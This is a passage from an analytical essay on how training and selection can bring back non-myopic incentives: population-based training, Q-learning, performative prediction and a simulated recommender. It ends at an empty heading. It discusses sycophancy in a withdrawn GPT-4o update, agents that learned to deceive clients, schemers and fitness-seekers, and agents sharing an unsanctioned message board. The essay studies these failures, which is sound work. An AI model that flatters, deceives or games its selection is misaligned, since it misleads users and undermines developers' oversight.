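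The learners cooperated only when $T$ was greater than 1. A short calculation shows why. Take the state at the start of the interval as given. On the first step, cooperating costs 1/2 and brings no benefit inside the interval from an earlier move. On each of the other $T-1$ steps, a learner that always cooperates earns 1/2 more than one that always defects. The total difference is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(T-1) = \tfrac{1}{2}(T-2).$$

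| Interval $T$ | Gain in summed reward from always cooperating |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0 |
| 10 | 4 |
| 100 | 49 |

At an interval of one step, the outer loop is another myopic learner and speeds up the move to defection. At two steps it should be neutral. At longer intervals it favours cooperation, although the inner loop still pushes towards defection. Cooperation did increase between intervals of 10 and 100 steps, but it never approached the level that PBT reached at short intervals.

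This control shows that the effect does not require an evolutionary algorithm. Any sufficiently strong process that adjusts a learner according to its reward over several steps can bring back the incentive that a discount factor of 0 was meant to hide. The failure is fairly easy to notice here because the outer loop's objective explicitly sums reward over those steps. With PBT, the score came from a single step, so its definition did not reveal the longer horizon.

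### Discarding every model that fails

A thought experiment from a 2019 online discussion uses an even simpler outer loop. At the end of every episode, the training algorithm checks whether the model achieved the episode's goal. If the model failed, the algorithm replaces all its parameters with random ones; otherwise it leaves them unchanged. The commenter who proposed this expected that, after a long enough time, training would end with a model that achieves the goal in every future episode, if such a model exists.

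The algorithm never adds up reward across episodes, and it doesn't compare models, because it has only one at a time. But a model stays in place only as long as it keeps succeeding. If its actions in one episode make the next one harder, it is likely to fail and be replaced.

We can apply the rule to the game by treating each round as an episode and a reward of at least 0 as success. A defector that inherits a cooperative state earns 1/2 and survives. But its defection creates a state in which either move earns less than 0, so it fails in the next round. A model that starts from a cooperative state and always cooperates earns 0 in every round, so it survives forever. One that cooperates 99% of the time lasts about 100 rounds. The rule therefore ends up selecting a cooperator, even though it is based only on the current reward, which is always higher for defection.

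More generally, suppose a random draw produces some type of model with probability $f$, and that this type succeeds in an episode with probability $q$. On average it lasts $1/(1-q)$ episodes, so the share of time it spends in place is proportional to

$$\frac{f}{1-q}.$$

Suppose that one in a hundred randomly chosen models prepares the next episode for itself and succeeds 99.9% of the time as a result, while the others succeed half the time. The preparers last 1,000 episodes on average and the others last two, so a preparer is in place about 83% of the time.

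The commenter first thought the argument also covered gradient descent, but later withdrew this. Gradient descent adjusts a model's weights in small steps to reduce its current error. If a model does worse in the current episode to do better in later ones, gradient descent moves it away from that behaviour. The commenter still thought the argument might apply to evolutionary algorithms. Krueger's test results fit this revised view, since the learners mostly defected under gradient updates alone and cooperated when PBT kept or discarded whole models.

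Another participant objected that the algorithm shouldn't count as "episodic", because it optimises total performance and ignores the boundaries between episodes. That seems to describe its effect correctly. But someone else pointed out that they had to simulate the algorithm in their head to see this, since each decision uses only the current episode's result. The objector granted that there is no mechanical way to check, and suggested asking whether the algorithm is more likely to produce a policy with a given property. This algorithm is clearly more likely to produce policies that raise reward in future episodes, because any policy that persists for a long time must do so.

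### Selection by developers

Developers who never use PBT still select between models. They try different hyperparameters and keep the best run. They save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training and choose the one with the best results. They also run A/B tests, in which different users get different versions of a product, and release the version that does better. Each of these practices can act as an outer loop, with people deciding what to copy.

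Selection between models can favour a model for creating conditions that raise its score only if its behaviour can change the conditions under which developers score it. If they score checkpoints on a fixed set of questions, no checkpoint can make the questions easier. But if the same users stay with one version for a month in an A/B test, whatever it does to their expectations in the first week affects their ratings in the fourth. The test compares ratings over the whole month, even if training credits each reply only with its own rating.

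The number of candidates limits the amount of selection. Choosing one of $N$ candidates supplies at most $\log_2 N$ bits of information, which is one bit for an A/B test between two versions and five bits for choosing the best of 32 training runs. If a fraction $f$ of candidates have some property, the chance that the chosen model has it is at most $Nf$. For a property that occurs in one candidate in a million, choosing the best of 20 raises the chance to at most 0.002%.

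Whether selection between models is enough to produce this behaviour depends on how common it already is among the candidates. Choosing the best of 20 candidates provides fewer than five bits of information, far too little to build an elaborate scheme for changing users' preferences. But if 5% of candidates tend to make users dependent on them, and models with that tendency always score highest, choosing the best of 20 produces a dependency-creating model 64% of the time. Language models learn many social behaviours from text before anyone compares versions, so selection may only have to pick out a behaviour that some candidates already have.

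Selection also accumulates when each generation starts from the previous winner. Five releases, each chosen from 16 candidates, supply up to 20 bits of information, enough to pick out one possibility in a million. In practice, selection for any one behavior is much weaker, because the scores are noisy and developers also select for accuracy, speed and cost. But if developers study why one version did well and design the next accordingly, they add their own knowledge to the information from selection. The effect of selection could be studied fairly easily by varying the number of candidates and generations in a simulation with persistent users.

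There is a good argument that choosing between finished models is much gentler than training on the same score. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, an online essay, imagines that 10% of the available training methods produce an aligned model, meaning one with the goals its developers intended. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If developers add the test to the training objective, the essay expects a model that passes to be aligned only about 10% of the time, because training can teach a misaligned model to pass. If they discard each failure and try another method until a model passes, the chance is

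$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1} = 50\%.$$

Choosing between finished models doesn't search for ways around the test, so the test remains informative. The essay concedes that real developers use earlier results to decide what to try next, which brings them somewhat closer to training on the test. A commenter also noted that nearly all of the methods may work, or nearly all may fail, in which case choosing between them achieves little.

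Selection between models can work against developers. Suppose that 10% of candidate chatbots make their users easier to please, and that an A/B test passes 90% of these and 10% of the rest. Half of the chatbots that pass will make their users easier to please. The test measured the wrong thing, so no candidate had to discover how to beat it.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. It also explains in unusual detail how a company selects a model partly on user approval.

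During training, OpenAI added a reward for user approval, based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give to replies. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Approval also influenced the decision to release. Before a launch, OpenAI runs automated evaluations, has experienced staff try the model, and conducts an A/B test with a small number of users, which measures thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. In this case the automated evaluations generally looked good, and users in the test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations used for deployment decisions measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the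 model because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

The outer loop didn't correct the inner one, because both relied partly on the same kind of approval. Flattering replies could earn thumbs-ups in training and again when models were compared in the A/B test. However, OpenAI's account doesn't show that selection between models caused the sycophancy. It doesn't say how many candidates were compared or whether a less flattering one lost. The ratings used in training could have produced the behaviour without any selection between models, as Williams and colleagues found with their simulated users. OpenAI also doesn't report that the model changed what its users wanted. Flattery can earn a high rating immediately without changing users' preferences.

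In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its earlier and shorter account, OpenAI blames the sycophancy on focusing too much on short-term feedback and not fully accounting for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. It planned to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction instead. This might well reduce flattery, if users tire of it or regret the advice they got. But a longer horizon also gives a model credit for lasting changes in its users, including changes that make them easier to satisfy. A company that wants to avoid both problems can't rely on user satisfaction alone, over any period.

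The people who made the decision had heard the testers' doubts and could have acted on them, whereas PBT would have used only the score. After the failure, OpenAI said it would treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B results look good. It also restored the earlier model within a few days, which was possible because the behaviour was obvious to many users. A slow change in what users want might not be obvious to them.

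### What experiments on language models have tested

Krueger's learners were tiny, and a brief search found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that repeats the test using language models with selection between them. The closest is *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), in which language models competed for contracts. In each of 50 scenarios, two agents received private descriptions of their abilities and costs, then made bids to a client, played by another language model, that saw only their claims. An auditor with access to the private descriptions counted the false claims.

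After a session, an agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions. When the rules allowed deception, the win rate of one model, Qwen3-Max-Preview, rose from 12% to 56% after it revised its instructions, and its bids became more deceptive. A client with a false belief is easier to win over, so the agents were creating a condition for their own success.

Ying and colleagues describe deception as an evolutionarily stable strategy, which normally means one that no rival strategy can displace once most of the population uses it. Their experiment can't establish this, because each agent revised its instructions only once and the researchers did not replace unsuccessful agents with copies of successful ones. The agents could also reason about why they had lost, so the change may have come from foresight. Deception was also common from the start. In the single-turn version, where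 agents could not revise anything, every model told at least one falsehood in at least 84% of its sessions.

A closer test would train several copies of a language model to maximise approval for each reply separately, and give each copy its own group of simulated users who remember earlier conversations. The experimenters would regularly replace the lowest-rated copies and compare this population with one in which they replaced none. If users changed more in the population with replacement, selection between models would have caused the difference.

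### Habits or planners

If an outer loop favours models that improve their own conditions, those models might have a habit that happened to work, or they might predict what will raise their later score. Acting from habit is selected self-fulfilment, while acting on such a prediction is planned self-fulfilment, even if selection made the model that way.

An online discussion of non-myopic AI systems used the example of 100 stamp-collecting agents. Gradient descent trains each agent on the number of stamps it collects each day, and every 50 days an outer loop replaces the 50 worst agents with copies of the 50 best. The essay that started the discussion said this selects for agents that maximise stamps over all days. A commenter disagreed, arguing that it produces agents that repeat whatever led to stamps in the past. Without predicting how many stamps it will get, such an agent might plant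 a tree today that becomes stamp paper next year.

A second commenter replied that planners would outcompete agents like these. If the post office moves, an agent with a habit keeps walking to the old address until training or selection corrects it. An agent with a model of the world can change its route as soon as it learns of the move. It can also prepare for situations that no earlier agent has faced. An outer loop doesn't rule out planners, since developers can use one to tune a system that already plans. DeepMind did so with AlphaZero, which plays Go by searching through possible continuations.

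The first commenter doubted that this advantage would hold outside simple environments. A planner chooses the action with the highest estimated value, so it tends to choose actions whose value it has overestimated. Even strong Go programs badly misjudge some positions. The second commenter answered that agents relying on habits also make such mistakes, and often worse ones.

Population-based training (PBT) made the learners in Krueger's game cooperate even though they couldn't plan, so selection between models can act on habits alone. None of the learners could become planners, so we can't learn from this game what happens when selection could produce one.

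Whether selection favours habits or planning probably depends largely on how fast the environment changes compared with selection. Under ideal conditions, PBT needs twelve rounds to spread a behaviour from one learner to a population of 1,000. If the condition that yields the highest score stays the same for hundreds of rounds, a habit has time to spread, and planning adds little. If that condition changes every five rounds, each habit is out of date before it becomes common, and an agent that can work out the new condition has a large advantage. Developers supply only a few bits of information by choosing between models, which is too little to create the ability to plan. But language models can already plan to some extent, so selection might only need to favour those that apply this ability to their own scores.

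*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* describes three kinds of motivation that could all lead to the behaviour that training selects most strongly, so behaviour during training may not show which one an AI has. "Fitness-seekers" want reward, or influence after deployment, for its own sake. "Schemers" want influence as a means to some other long-term goal. "Kludges" have a collection of narrower aims that happened to score well, such as agreeing with users or writing the expected test answers into a program. In a new environment, a competent fitness-seeker would look for new ways to get reward, while a kludge is unlikely to manage a strategy very different from those it learned in training. The essay adds that its model leaves out the effects of an AI reflecting on its own motives, which might matter more than selection.

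A commenter in another online discussion suggested an experiment that might distinguish a model that reasons about its training from one that has only habits. Developers would use some episodes to decide which whole models to copy and others to update parts of a model, and would label each episode with its purpose. A model that understands its training has reason to score as highly as possible in the copying episodes, but in the others it might give up some reward to avoid reinforcing behaviour it doesn't want to keep. A model with only habits has no reason to respond differently to the two labels. If a model consistently scored higher in the copying episodes, that would suggest it was reasoning about its training. Equal scores would be less informative, because a model that reasons about its training but cares only about reward might do its best in both.

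## Learning from correlation without looking ahead

A learner can cooperate in the game against its own previous move even when its discount factor is 0 and no outer loop copies the best-performing learners. Krueger and colleagues tested this with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and in 10 of 30 runs the agent cooperated most of the time. As in the other tests, it couldn't see its previous move.

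### Averaging what followed each action

Q-learning keeps an estimate $Q(a)$ of how good each action is. After action $a$ earns a reward $r$, the algorithm adjusts the estimate:

$$Q(a) \leftarrow Q(a) + \alpha\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(a') - Q(a)\big].$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and the term with $\gamma$ represents future rewards and vanishes when $\gamma = 0$. In this experiment, $Q(a)$ was the average of all rewards received immediately after $a$. The agent took the action with the higher estimate, except that with probability 0.1 it explored by choosing at random.

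If cooperations and defections were equally likely to follow a cooperation, the averages would correctly show defection ahead by 1/2. But the agent's own recent behaviour determines which state it inherits. Let $c$ be the share of its cooperations that followed a cooperation, and $d$ the share of its defections that did. Then the averages are

$$Q(\text{cooperate}) = c - 1, \qquad Q(\text{defect}) = d - \tfrac{1}{2},$$

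and cooperation looks at least as good whenever $c - d \ge 1/2$.

In the cooperative runs, both estimates hovered around −0.07. So $c$ was about 0.93 and $d$ about 0.43, which means that 7% of cooperations followed a defection and 43% of defections followed a cooperation. Since both moves averaged −0.07, so did the agent's reward overall. A long-run average of $(p-1)/2$ then gives a cooperation rate $p$ of about 86%, which fits the 80–90% that Krueger and colleagues observed. In a typical hundred moves, the agent would have done roughly this:

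| Move | Times after cooperating | Times after defecting | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 80 | 6 | −0.07 |
| Defect | 6 | 8 | −0.07 |

Defecting earns 1/2 more reward than cooperating in either state, but the two actions have the same average reward because the agent mostly cooperated in the better state and defected more often in the worse one. Similarly, a hospital that takes the sickest patients can have a higher death rate than its neighbour even if it treats every type of patient better.

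In the other runs the agent learned to defect, with estimates of about −0.92 for cooperating and −0.45 for defecting. In these runs, 8% of cooperations and 5% of defections followed a cooperation. The two shares are nearly equal, so the estimates differ by 0.47, close to the true advantage of defecting, which is 1/2.

### Why the agent keeps going back

An agent with a fixed preference would soon learn that defection brings more reward, because its random defections would be as likely as its cooperations to follow a cooperation. The correlation arises only if the agent switches its choice and then keeps the new one for a while.

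The experiment also needed help to produce it. Krueger and colleagues gave the agent one false memory of defecting after a defection, for a reward of −1/2, and made it start from a cooperative state. Without such a start, it always learned to defect. The following example starts with that memory and twenty cooperations in a row:

| Step | Move | Reward | Estimate for cooperating | Estimate for defecting |
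|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Cooperate | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 21 | Defect (at random) | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 22 | Cooperate (breaking a tie) | −1 | −0.05 | 0 |
| 23 | Defect | 1/2 | −0.05 | 0.17 |
| 24 | Defect | −1/2 | −0.05 | 0 |
| 25 | Defect | −1/2 | −0.05 | −0.10 |
| 26 | Cooperate | −1 | −0.09 | −0.10 |
| 27 | Cooperate | 0 | −0.09 | −0.10 |

Defection looks attractive at first, but its estimated value falls as the agent defects repeatedly. The estimate for cooperation stays at the high level it reached earlier, because the agent updates it only when it cooperates. By step 26, cooperation looks better again.

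*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) found a similar cycle when two Q-learners play an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Each estimates the value of cooperating mostly from periods when the other was cooperating too. When one switches to defection, the other soon follows, and joint defection lowers both learners' estimates of the value of defecting until they return to cooperation. The paper shows that the same mechanism can keep prices high between pricing algorithms that nobody designed to collude. The mechanism disappears if the algorithm updates every action's estimate at the same speed. This change should also work in the game against one's own previous move, since a good state would then raise the estimates for both actions equally and leave the comparison between them unchanged.

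In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) studied learners like this one in environments that respond to the learner's policy as well as its actions. They prove that if exploration fades but never stops, and the estimates become accurate whenever the policy settles, the learner can only settle on a "ratifiable" policy. A policy is ratifiable if every action it takes is the best one available, given that the learner follows that policy. Steady cooperation isn't ratifiable, because a steady cooperator would gain 1/2 by defecting. So lasting cooperation has to be a cycle rather than a settled policy. Krueger and colleagues haven't proved that their cycle lasts forever, but it was still going after 50,000 steps.

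The evidence is also limited because it comes from a tiny game with a contrived start, and two thirds of the runs ended in defection. Still, it refutes the claim that a discount factor of 0 guarantees myopic behaviour. The simple diagnosis of self-created conditions would also get this case wrong. The learning rule kept the cooperation because rewards had followed it, which makes it selected self-fulfilment inside a single learner. But the cooperation survives myopic training and doesn't depend on copying winners, so it could be mistaken for incidental.

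### Why policy gradients passed

The policy-gradient algorithm REINFORCE, using the same discount factor, learned to defect. A parameter $\theta$ sets the agent's probability $q$ of defecting. After a reward $r$, the algorithm changes $\theta$ in proportion to $(1-q)r$ if the agent defected and $-qr$ if it cooperated.

Inheriting a cooperative state adds 1 to the reward for either move. The average effect of this bonus on the update is

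$$q(1-q) - (1-q)q = 0,$$

so it cancels, and what remains is the 1/2 that defecting pays in either state. REINFORCE doesn't observe the state either, but it weights each reward by the probabilities in force when the agent moved. Q-learning pools rewards from periods when the agent had different habits and compares the totals.

If the Q-learner observed its previous move, it could keep separate estimates for each state, and defection would have the higher estimate in both. A real system often can't observe everything its past actions changed, such as its readers' beliefs.

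### Population-based training at an interval of one step

Population-based training (PBT) produced some cooperation even at an interval of one step, which a longer horizon can't explain. Krueger and colleagues suggest that PBT also exploits a correlation. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated a moment ago, so it probably inherits a good state.

This effect is strong because of the payoffs. A learner scores 1/2 or 0 if it cooperated on the previous step, and −1/2 or −1 if it defected. The previous move therefore determines most of the ranking, and the current move only separates learners whose previous moves were the same. PBT copies the high scorers' current weights, which are usually still similar to the weights that produced the previous move.

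Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five agents that always cooperate until one of them, A1, switches to defection. There is no inner loop, and after each round PBT replaces the worst agent with a copy of the best. A copied agent takes on new behaviour but still faces the consequences of its own last move. They follow the example for two rounds and then say that the cycle repeats. The same rules lead to the following rounds, choosing the lowest-numbered eligible agent when there is a tie for worst:

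| Round | A1 | A2 | A3–A5 | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, 1/2 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | A2 becomes a defector |
| 2 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, 1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | A1 copies A2 and stays a defector |
| 3 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | A1 becomes a cooperator |
| 4 | Cooperates, −1 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | A1 copies a cooperator and stays one |
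| 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | A2 becomes a cooperator |
| 6 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperates, −1 | Cooperate, 0 | A2 copies a cooperator and stays one |

From round 7 onwards, all five cooperate and score 0. Each defector gets one good round by exploiting its own past cooperation, and once no more agents switch to defecting, the defectors have the lowest scores. In a larger population, defection might keep spreading to new agents, but the earlier defectors would score badly and PBT would tend to replace them.

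Cooperation can also spread from a single agent, but only if that agent starts out having cooperated on the previous round. Among four steady defectors, such a cooperator scores 0 while the defectors score −1/2, so PBT copies it. The new copy scores −1 in its first round because the agent it replaced had defected, but PBT replaces it with another copy of the cooperator, so it keeps cooperating. An agent that switches from defection to cooperation among steady defectors scores −1 at once, and PBT turns it back into a defector.

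### One's own choice as evidence

The learners discussed so far act only from habit. A more capable model could reason its way to cooperation, even if it cared only about today's reward. Suppose a new agent plays each day's round and knows that yesterday's agent was almost the same program. It can't change yesterday's move, but its own choice is evidence of what that move was.

If $m$ is the probability that yesterday's agent chose as today's does, the expected rewards given each choice are

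$$\text{cooperate: } m - 1, \qquad \text{defect: } \tfrac{1}{2} - m.$$

Cooperation has the higher expected reward when $m$ is above 3/4. At $m = 0.9$, the expected reward is −0.1 for cooperating and −0.4 for defecting. The agent then cooperates and raises tomorrow's reward, even though it doesn't care about that reward. Even the first agent in the series, which has no predecessor to benefit from, might cooperate if it doesn't know that it is the first.

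Decision theorists have long disagreed about whether this is good reasoning. Evidential decision theory judges an action by what one should expect on learning that one had taken it, while causal decision theory holds fixed whatever the action can't influence. According to the decision theory textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, evidential decision theory requires the possible states of the world that an agent considers to be probabilistically independent of its actions, while causal decision theory requires only causal independence. Yesterday's move is causally but not probabilistically independent of today's, so a causal reasoner defects and an evidential one may cooperate. The online essay *Can you control the past?* defends the evidential side of such cases using a prisoner's dilemma between two identical programs with the same inputs. It argues that one can in some sense "control"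 events that one has no causal effect on, including past ones.

The standard example is Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent box containing $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would leave the transparent one. Bell and colleagues use a version in which the reward is 10 or 0 for taking one box and 15 or 5 for taking both, depending on the prediction. Dividing these rewards by 10 and subtracting 1 gives the payoffs of the game against one's own previous move, with the prediction replacing that move.

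Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past*, shows that an agent that repeats whatever earned high rewards in similar problems ends up following evidential decision theory. Bell and colleagues, who prove that their own learners can settle only on ratifiable policies, point out that results like Oesterheld's usually concern a learner that assigns values to whole policies, or whatever else it chooses between. Their learners choose a policy but assign values to single actions, so the two results need not conflict. PBT is closer to a learner that assigns values to whole policies, since it scores and copies whole models.

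Some researchers want learners to do better in such environments, which here means cooperating. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites Bell and colleagues' result as a reason to evaluate policies more directly. Such an improvement could make a learner fail Krueger's test.

### When training removes the reasoning

The worry about evidential reasoning has a good reply. Myopic gradient updates compare today's two possible moves with yesterday's move already fixed, and cooperating always earns 1/2 less reward than defecting. Training therefore weakens whatever reasoning led the agent to cooperate, even if a philosopher would consider that reasoning sound.

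This protection stops when training stops, so a deployed model could start to reason this way in situations that its training never covered. It also works only if the reasoning lowers reward at the time. If pursuing a gain after training makes a model perform better during training, gradient updates reinforce that motive along with the performance. The kind of update matters too, since Q-learning and population-based training can both reward cooperation that a myopic policy gradient would penalise.

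The discount factor doesn't determine which situations an update compares, only which rewards it counts. In this game, a learning procedure is myopic only if, at every stage where reward affects the model, it compares cooperating and defecting from the same inherited state or corrects for the difference. Engineers who call a system myopic therefore have to show that this holds for the inner loop, any outer loop and their own choice between finished models. Swapping learners between copies of the environment breaks the link between a learner's habits and the state it inherits. In Krueger's tests, this eliminated the Q-learning failures without changing the discount factor.

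## Environments that persist from one episode to the next

Engineers can end an episode and load a fresh problem while most of what the system has changed stays in place. Few systems that deal with people or share computers begin each episode in a state independent of their earlier actions, as a complete reset requires. At least five things tend to survive a reset:

| What persists | What one episode can change | How this can raise a later score |
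|---|---|---|
| Users and their tastes | Who comes back, and what they like | Their clicks become easier to predict, or their approval easier to win |
| Logged data | Which cases the log contains | Engineers train and test the next model on cases that the last one produced |
| Raters and their standards | What a rater has come to expect | The same answer gets a higher mark |
| Shared files and services | A test server, or a message that another run can read | A later run starts with an easier task |
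| The model's own weights | Which answers the model tends to give | The marks become easier to earn if the model also does the marking |

*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters et al., 2013) describes several of these effects in Bing's advertising system. For each results page, the system estimates which ads will attract clicks, places them and charges advertisers for the clicks. Although each page looks like a complete episode, the placement also affects whether users return, how much advertisers bid next time, and what data later models learn from. Users who see too many irrelevant ads can learn to ignore ads altogether.

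Engineers can also be wrong about which runs are separate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report on an incident at OpenAI in which AI agents used a shared message board that the company had not sanctioned. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary under the same title, writes that about 1,200 agents used it, each in its own sandbox. The incident shows that separate sandboxes don't guarantee independent runs, though it isn't evidence that training rewarded any agent for helping a later one.

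### A forecast that retraining makes true

Suppose a town publishes a forecast of how many thousand people will come to its weekly market. People like a crowd, so if the forecast is $f$, the attendance averages $1 + 0.8f$. Every week the town's engineers retrain the forecasting model on the latest attendance. If they start from a forecast of 0, the averages develop as follows:

| Retrainings so far | Forecast | Average attendance | Squared error of the forecast |
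|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.8 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 2.44 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 2.44 | 2.95 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 2.95 | 3.36 | 0.17 |

After $n$ retrainings the forecast is $5(1 - 0.8^n)$. Each week it moves a fifth of the remaining distance to 5, and after eleven weeks it is within 10% of 5.

Each retraining step fits the forecast to last week's attendance, without looking ahead or accounting for the forecast's influence on attendance. That influence makes each new forecast less accurate. A forecast of 1.8 would have been right for the previous week, but publishing it brings in 2,440 people. The error still shrinks over time because the forecast gradually catches up with the attendance it produces.

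Eventually the town forecasts 5,000 people and 5,000 come, although only 1,000 would have come after a forecast of 0. This is incidental self-fulfilment, because the model caused the attendance that makes it accurate, but the retraining never favoured large crowds as a way to improve accuracy.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced a formal theory of such loops, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner later surveyed the theory. In one of the 2020 paper's examples, a bank predicts that a customer may default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) makes the stronger claim that predictions influence outcomes in this way whenever they concern people.

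### Stable and optimal models

A retraining loop can only come to rest at a model that is already the best one for the data it produces. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. In the notation for risk used earlier, where $D(\theta)$ is the data that arise once model $\theta$ is in use, a stable model $\theta_S$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{Risk}(\theta_S, D(\theta_S)) \le \mathrm{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta_S)) \quad \text{for every } \theta.$$

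A performatively optimal model $\theta_O$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{Risk}(\theta_O, D(\theta_O)) \le \mathrm{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta)) \quad \text{for every } \theta.$$

The stability test compares all models on the data that the current model produced. The optimality test evaluates each model on the data that it would itself produce, so a model can pass by making its data easier to predict.

For the market, the stable forecast and the optimal one are both 5, provided that the random variation in attendance doesn't depend on the forecast. The two come apart if a forecast can also make the outcome less random. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. With one choice of their parameters, a forecast that heads has probability $0.5 + \theta$ makes the true probability $0.6 + 0.3\theta$:

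| | Forecast for heads | True probability of heads | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 64.3% | 64.3% | 0.2296 |
| Optimal | 75% | 67.5% | 0.2250 |

The optimal forecast overstates how lopsided the coin is by 7.5 percentage points, but it also makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. The same trade-off appeared in Krueger's prediction test, where a bad guess for one number removed the randomness from another.

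Ordinary retraining doesn't find this exchange, because if the engineers published 75%, they would see heads 67.5% of the time and lower the forecast. A procedure that scores each model on the outcomes it causes does expose the incentive to steer. According to *Performative Power* (2022), firms with a lot of influence over the people whose behavior they predict can steer them this way.

How far a stable model is from an optimal one depends on the problem. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the two are close together if the data respond weakly to the model and the loss function is well behaved. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out that a stable model can be far from optimal, and they develop algorithms that search for the optimum directly. Those algorithms are useful to an operator who wants the model to influence the data. On the news site, they would optimize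 for the accuracy that the engineers regard as cheating.

A retraining loop may also never settle. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges if the data respond weakly enough to the model's predictions. For the market, this means that each extra person in the forecast must change attendance by less than one person. If the response were 1.2 instead of 0.8, the forecasts would run 1, 2.2, 3.64 and grow without limit. If it were −0.8, because people now avoid crowds, they would run 1, 0.2, 0.84 and continue alternating above and below 0.56, getting closer each time. In another of their examples, the outcome is 1 if the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise, so each forecast of 0 or 1 makes itself wrong and retraining alternates between the two forever.

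Both can happen to the same model. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, consider an app that learns from its existing users to draw conclusions about everyone who might use it. In the worst case, the existing users fulfil the predictions while the wider population does the opposite, so the model looks better in its own data than it is. They also find a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. For example, once the town publishes a forecast of 5 for the market every week, its records no longer show whether the forecast attracts people or 5,000 would come anyway. The engineers would have to publish some different forecasts to find out.

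### The simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues built a simulated news site to see what happens when an outer loop works on an environment that already drifts. The site has ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step a reader arrives, the recommender chooses the type of article at the top of the page, and the reader clicks on something. The visit then has two lasting effects:

- Readers of that type become more or less loyal, in proportion to their interest in the top article. Loyal types visit more often.
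- Their interest in the top article's topic grows slightly, at the expense of other topics.

The recommender was a small neural network that learned only to predict the current click. Krueger and colleagues trained 20 recommenders at a time, each on its own copy of the site with the same initial readers. They ran 20 trials with population-based training (PBT) and 20 without it, matching the random seeds. PBT ranked the recommenders by accuracy every ten steps and copied the best over the worst. It didn't adjust any hyperparameters, so copying was its only effect.

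The site's rules made the readership drift even without PBT. For example, if a type's interest in the top article is 0.5, one visit raises its odds of visiting again by about 1.5% relative to every other type. A type that visits more often gets more of these increases, so an early lead tends to grow. After a few hundred steps, one type typically made up almost the whole audience.

Recommenders trained with population-based training (PBT) became accurate sooner, and their audience and its interests changed faster. Interests also changed more overall. Krueger and colleagues then compared recommenders with the same accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, those trained with PBT had changed their audience more than the others had, but below 60% they had changed it less. Krueger and colleagues conclude that only fairly strong recommenders can exploit the incentive that PBT reveals.

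The results held for other settings as long as the initial audience was fairly even and loyalty changed faster than interests. However, the paper's equations probably differ from the simulation that produced these results. Under the printed equations, no article could attract more than about a quarter of a type's clicks, which would make 60% accuracy impossible. Krueger and colleagues also call the environment an extremely crude representation of reality. The simulation is better evidence that selection can speed up drift than of how much it would speed up drift on a real site.

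### Telling incidental drift from selected drift

The trials without PBT show how much incidental drift comes from readers' reactions and ordinary learning. Without them, someone could easily blame selection for all of the drift. Only the extra drift in the trials with PBT may be selected self-fulfilment. If interests moved by 0.2 without PBT and by 0.3 with it, selection would account for at most a third of the 0.3 change.

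Even the excess drift may be partly a side effect of PBT making recommenders accurate sooner. An accurate recommender shows readers more of what they already like, which strengthens their loyalty and their interests. The comparison at equal accuracy is meant to control for this, but drift also raises accuracy, so two recommenders may have reached 65% in different ways. Recommenders trained with PBT also pass through the lower levels of accuracy early, before their readers have had much time to change, which might explain why they showed less drift below 60%.

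In a third group of trials, PBT could rank the recommenders by their accuracy on a frozen copy of the original readers. PBT would still spread good predictors, but driving readers away would no longer improve a recommender's rank. If the audience drifted faster under ordinary PBT than in this group, the likely cause would be selection for the drift itself.

On a live service, engineers would also need separate populations for each condition. Bottou and colleagues say they can easily split users into two groups, but advertisers compete in the same auctions. They think controlling for users and advertisers at once is probably impossible, and a typical experiment already takes a couple of months. A company could therefore see its market drift without being able to run the comparison needed to explain it. Rotating the recommenders between copies of the site wouldn't resolve this either, since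 it made little difference to the drift in Krueger's simulation.

### A model that marks its own answers

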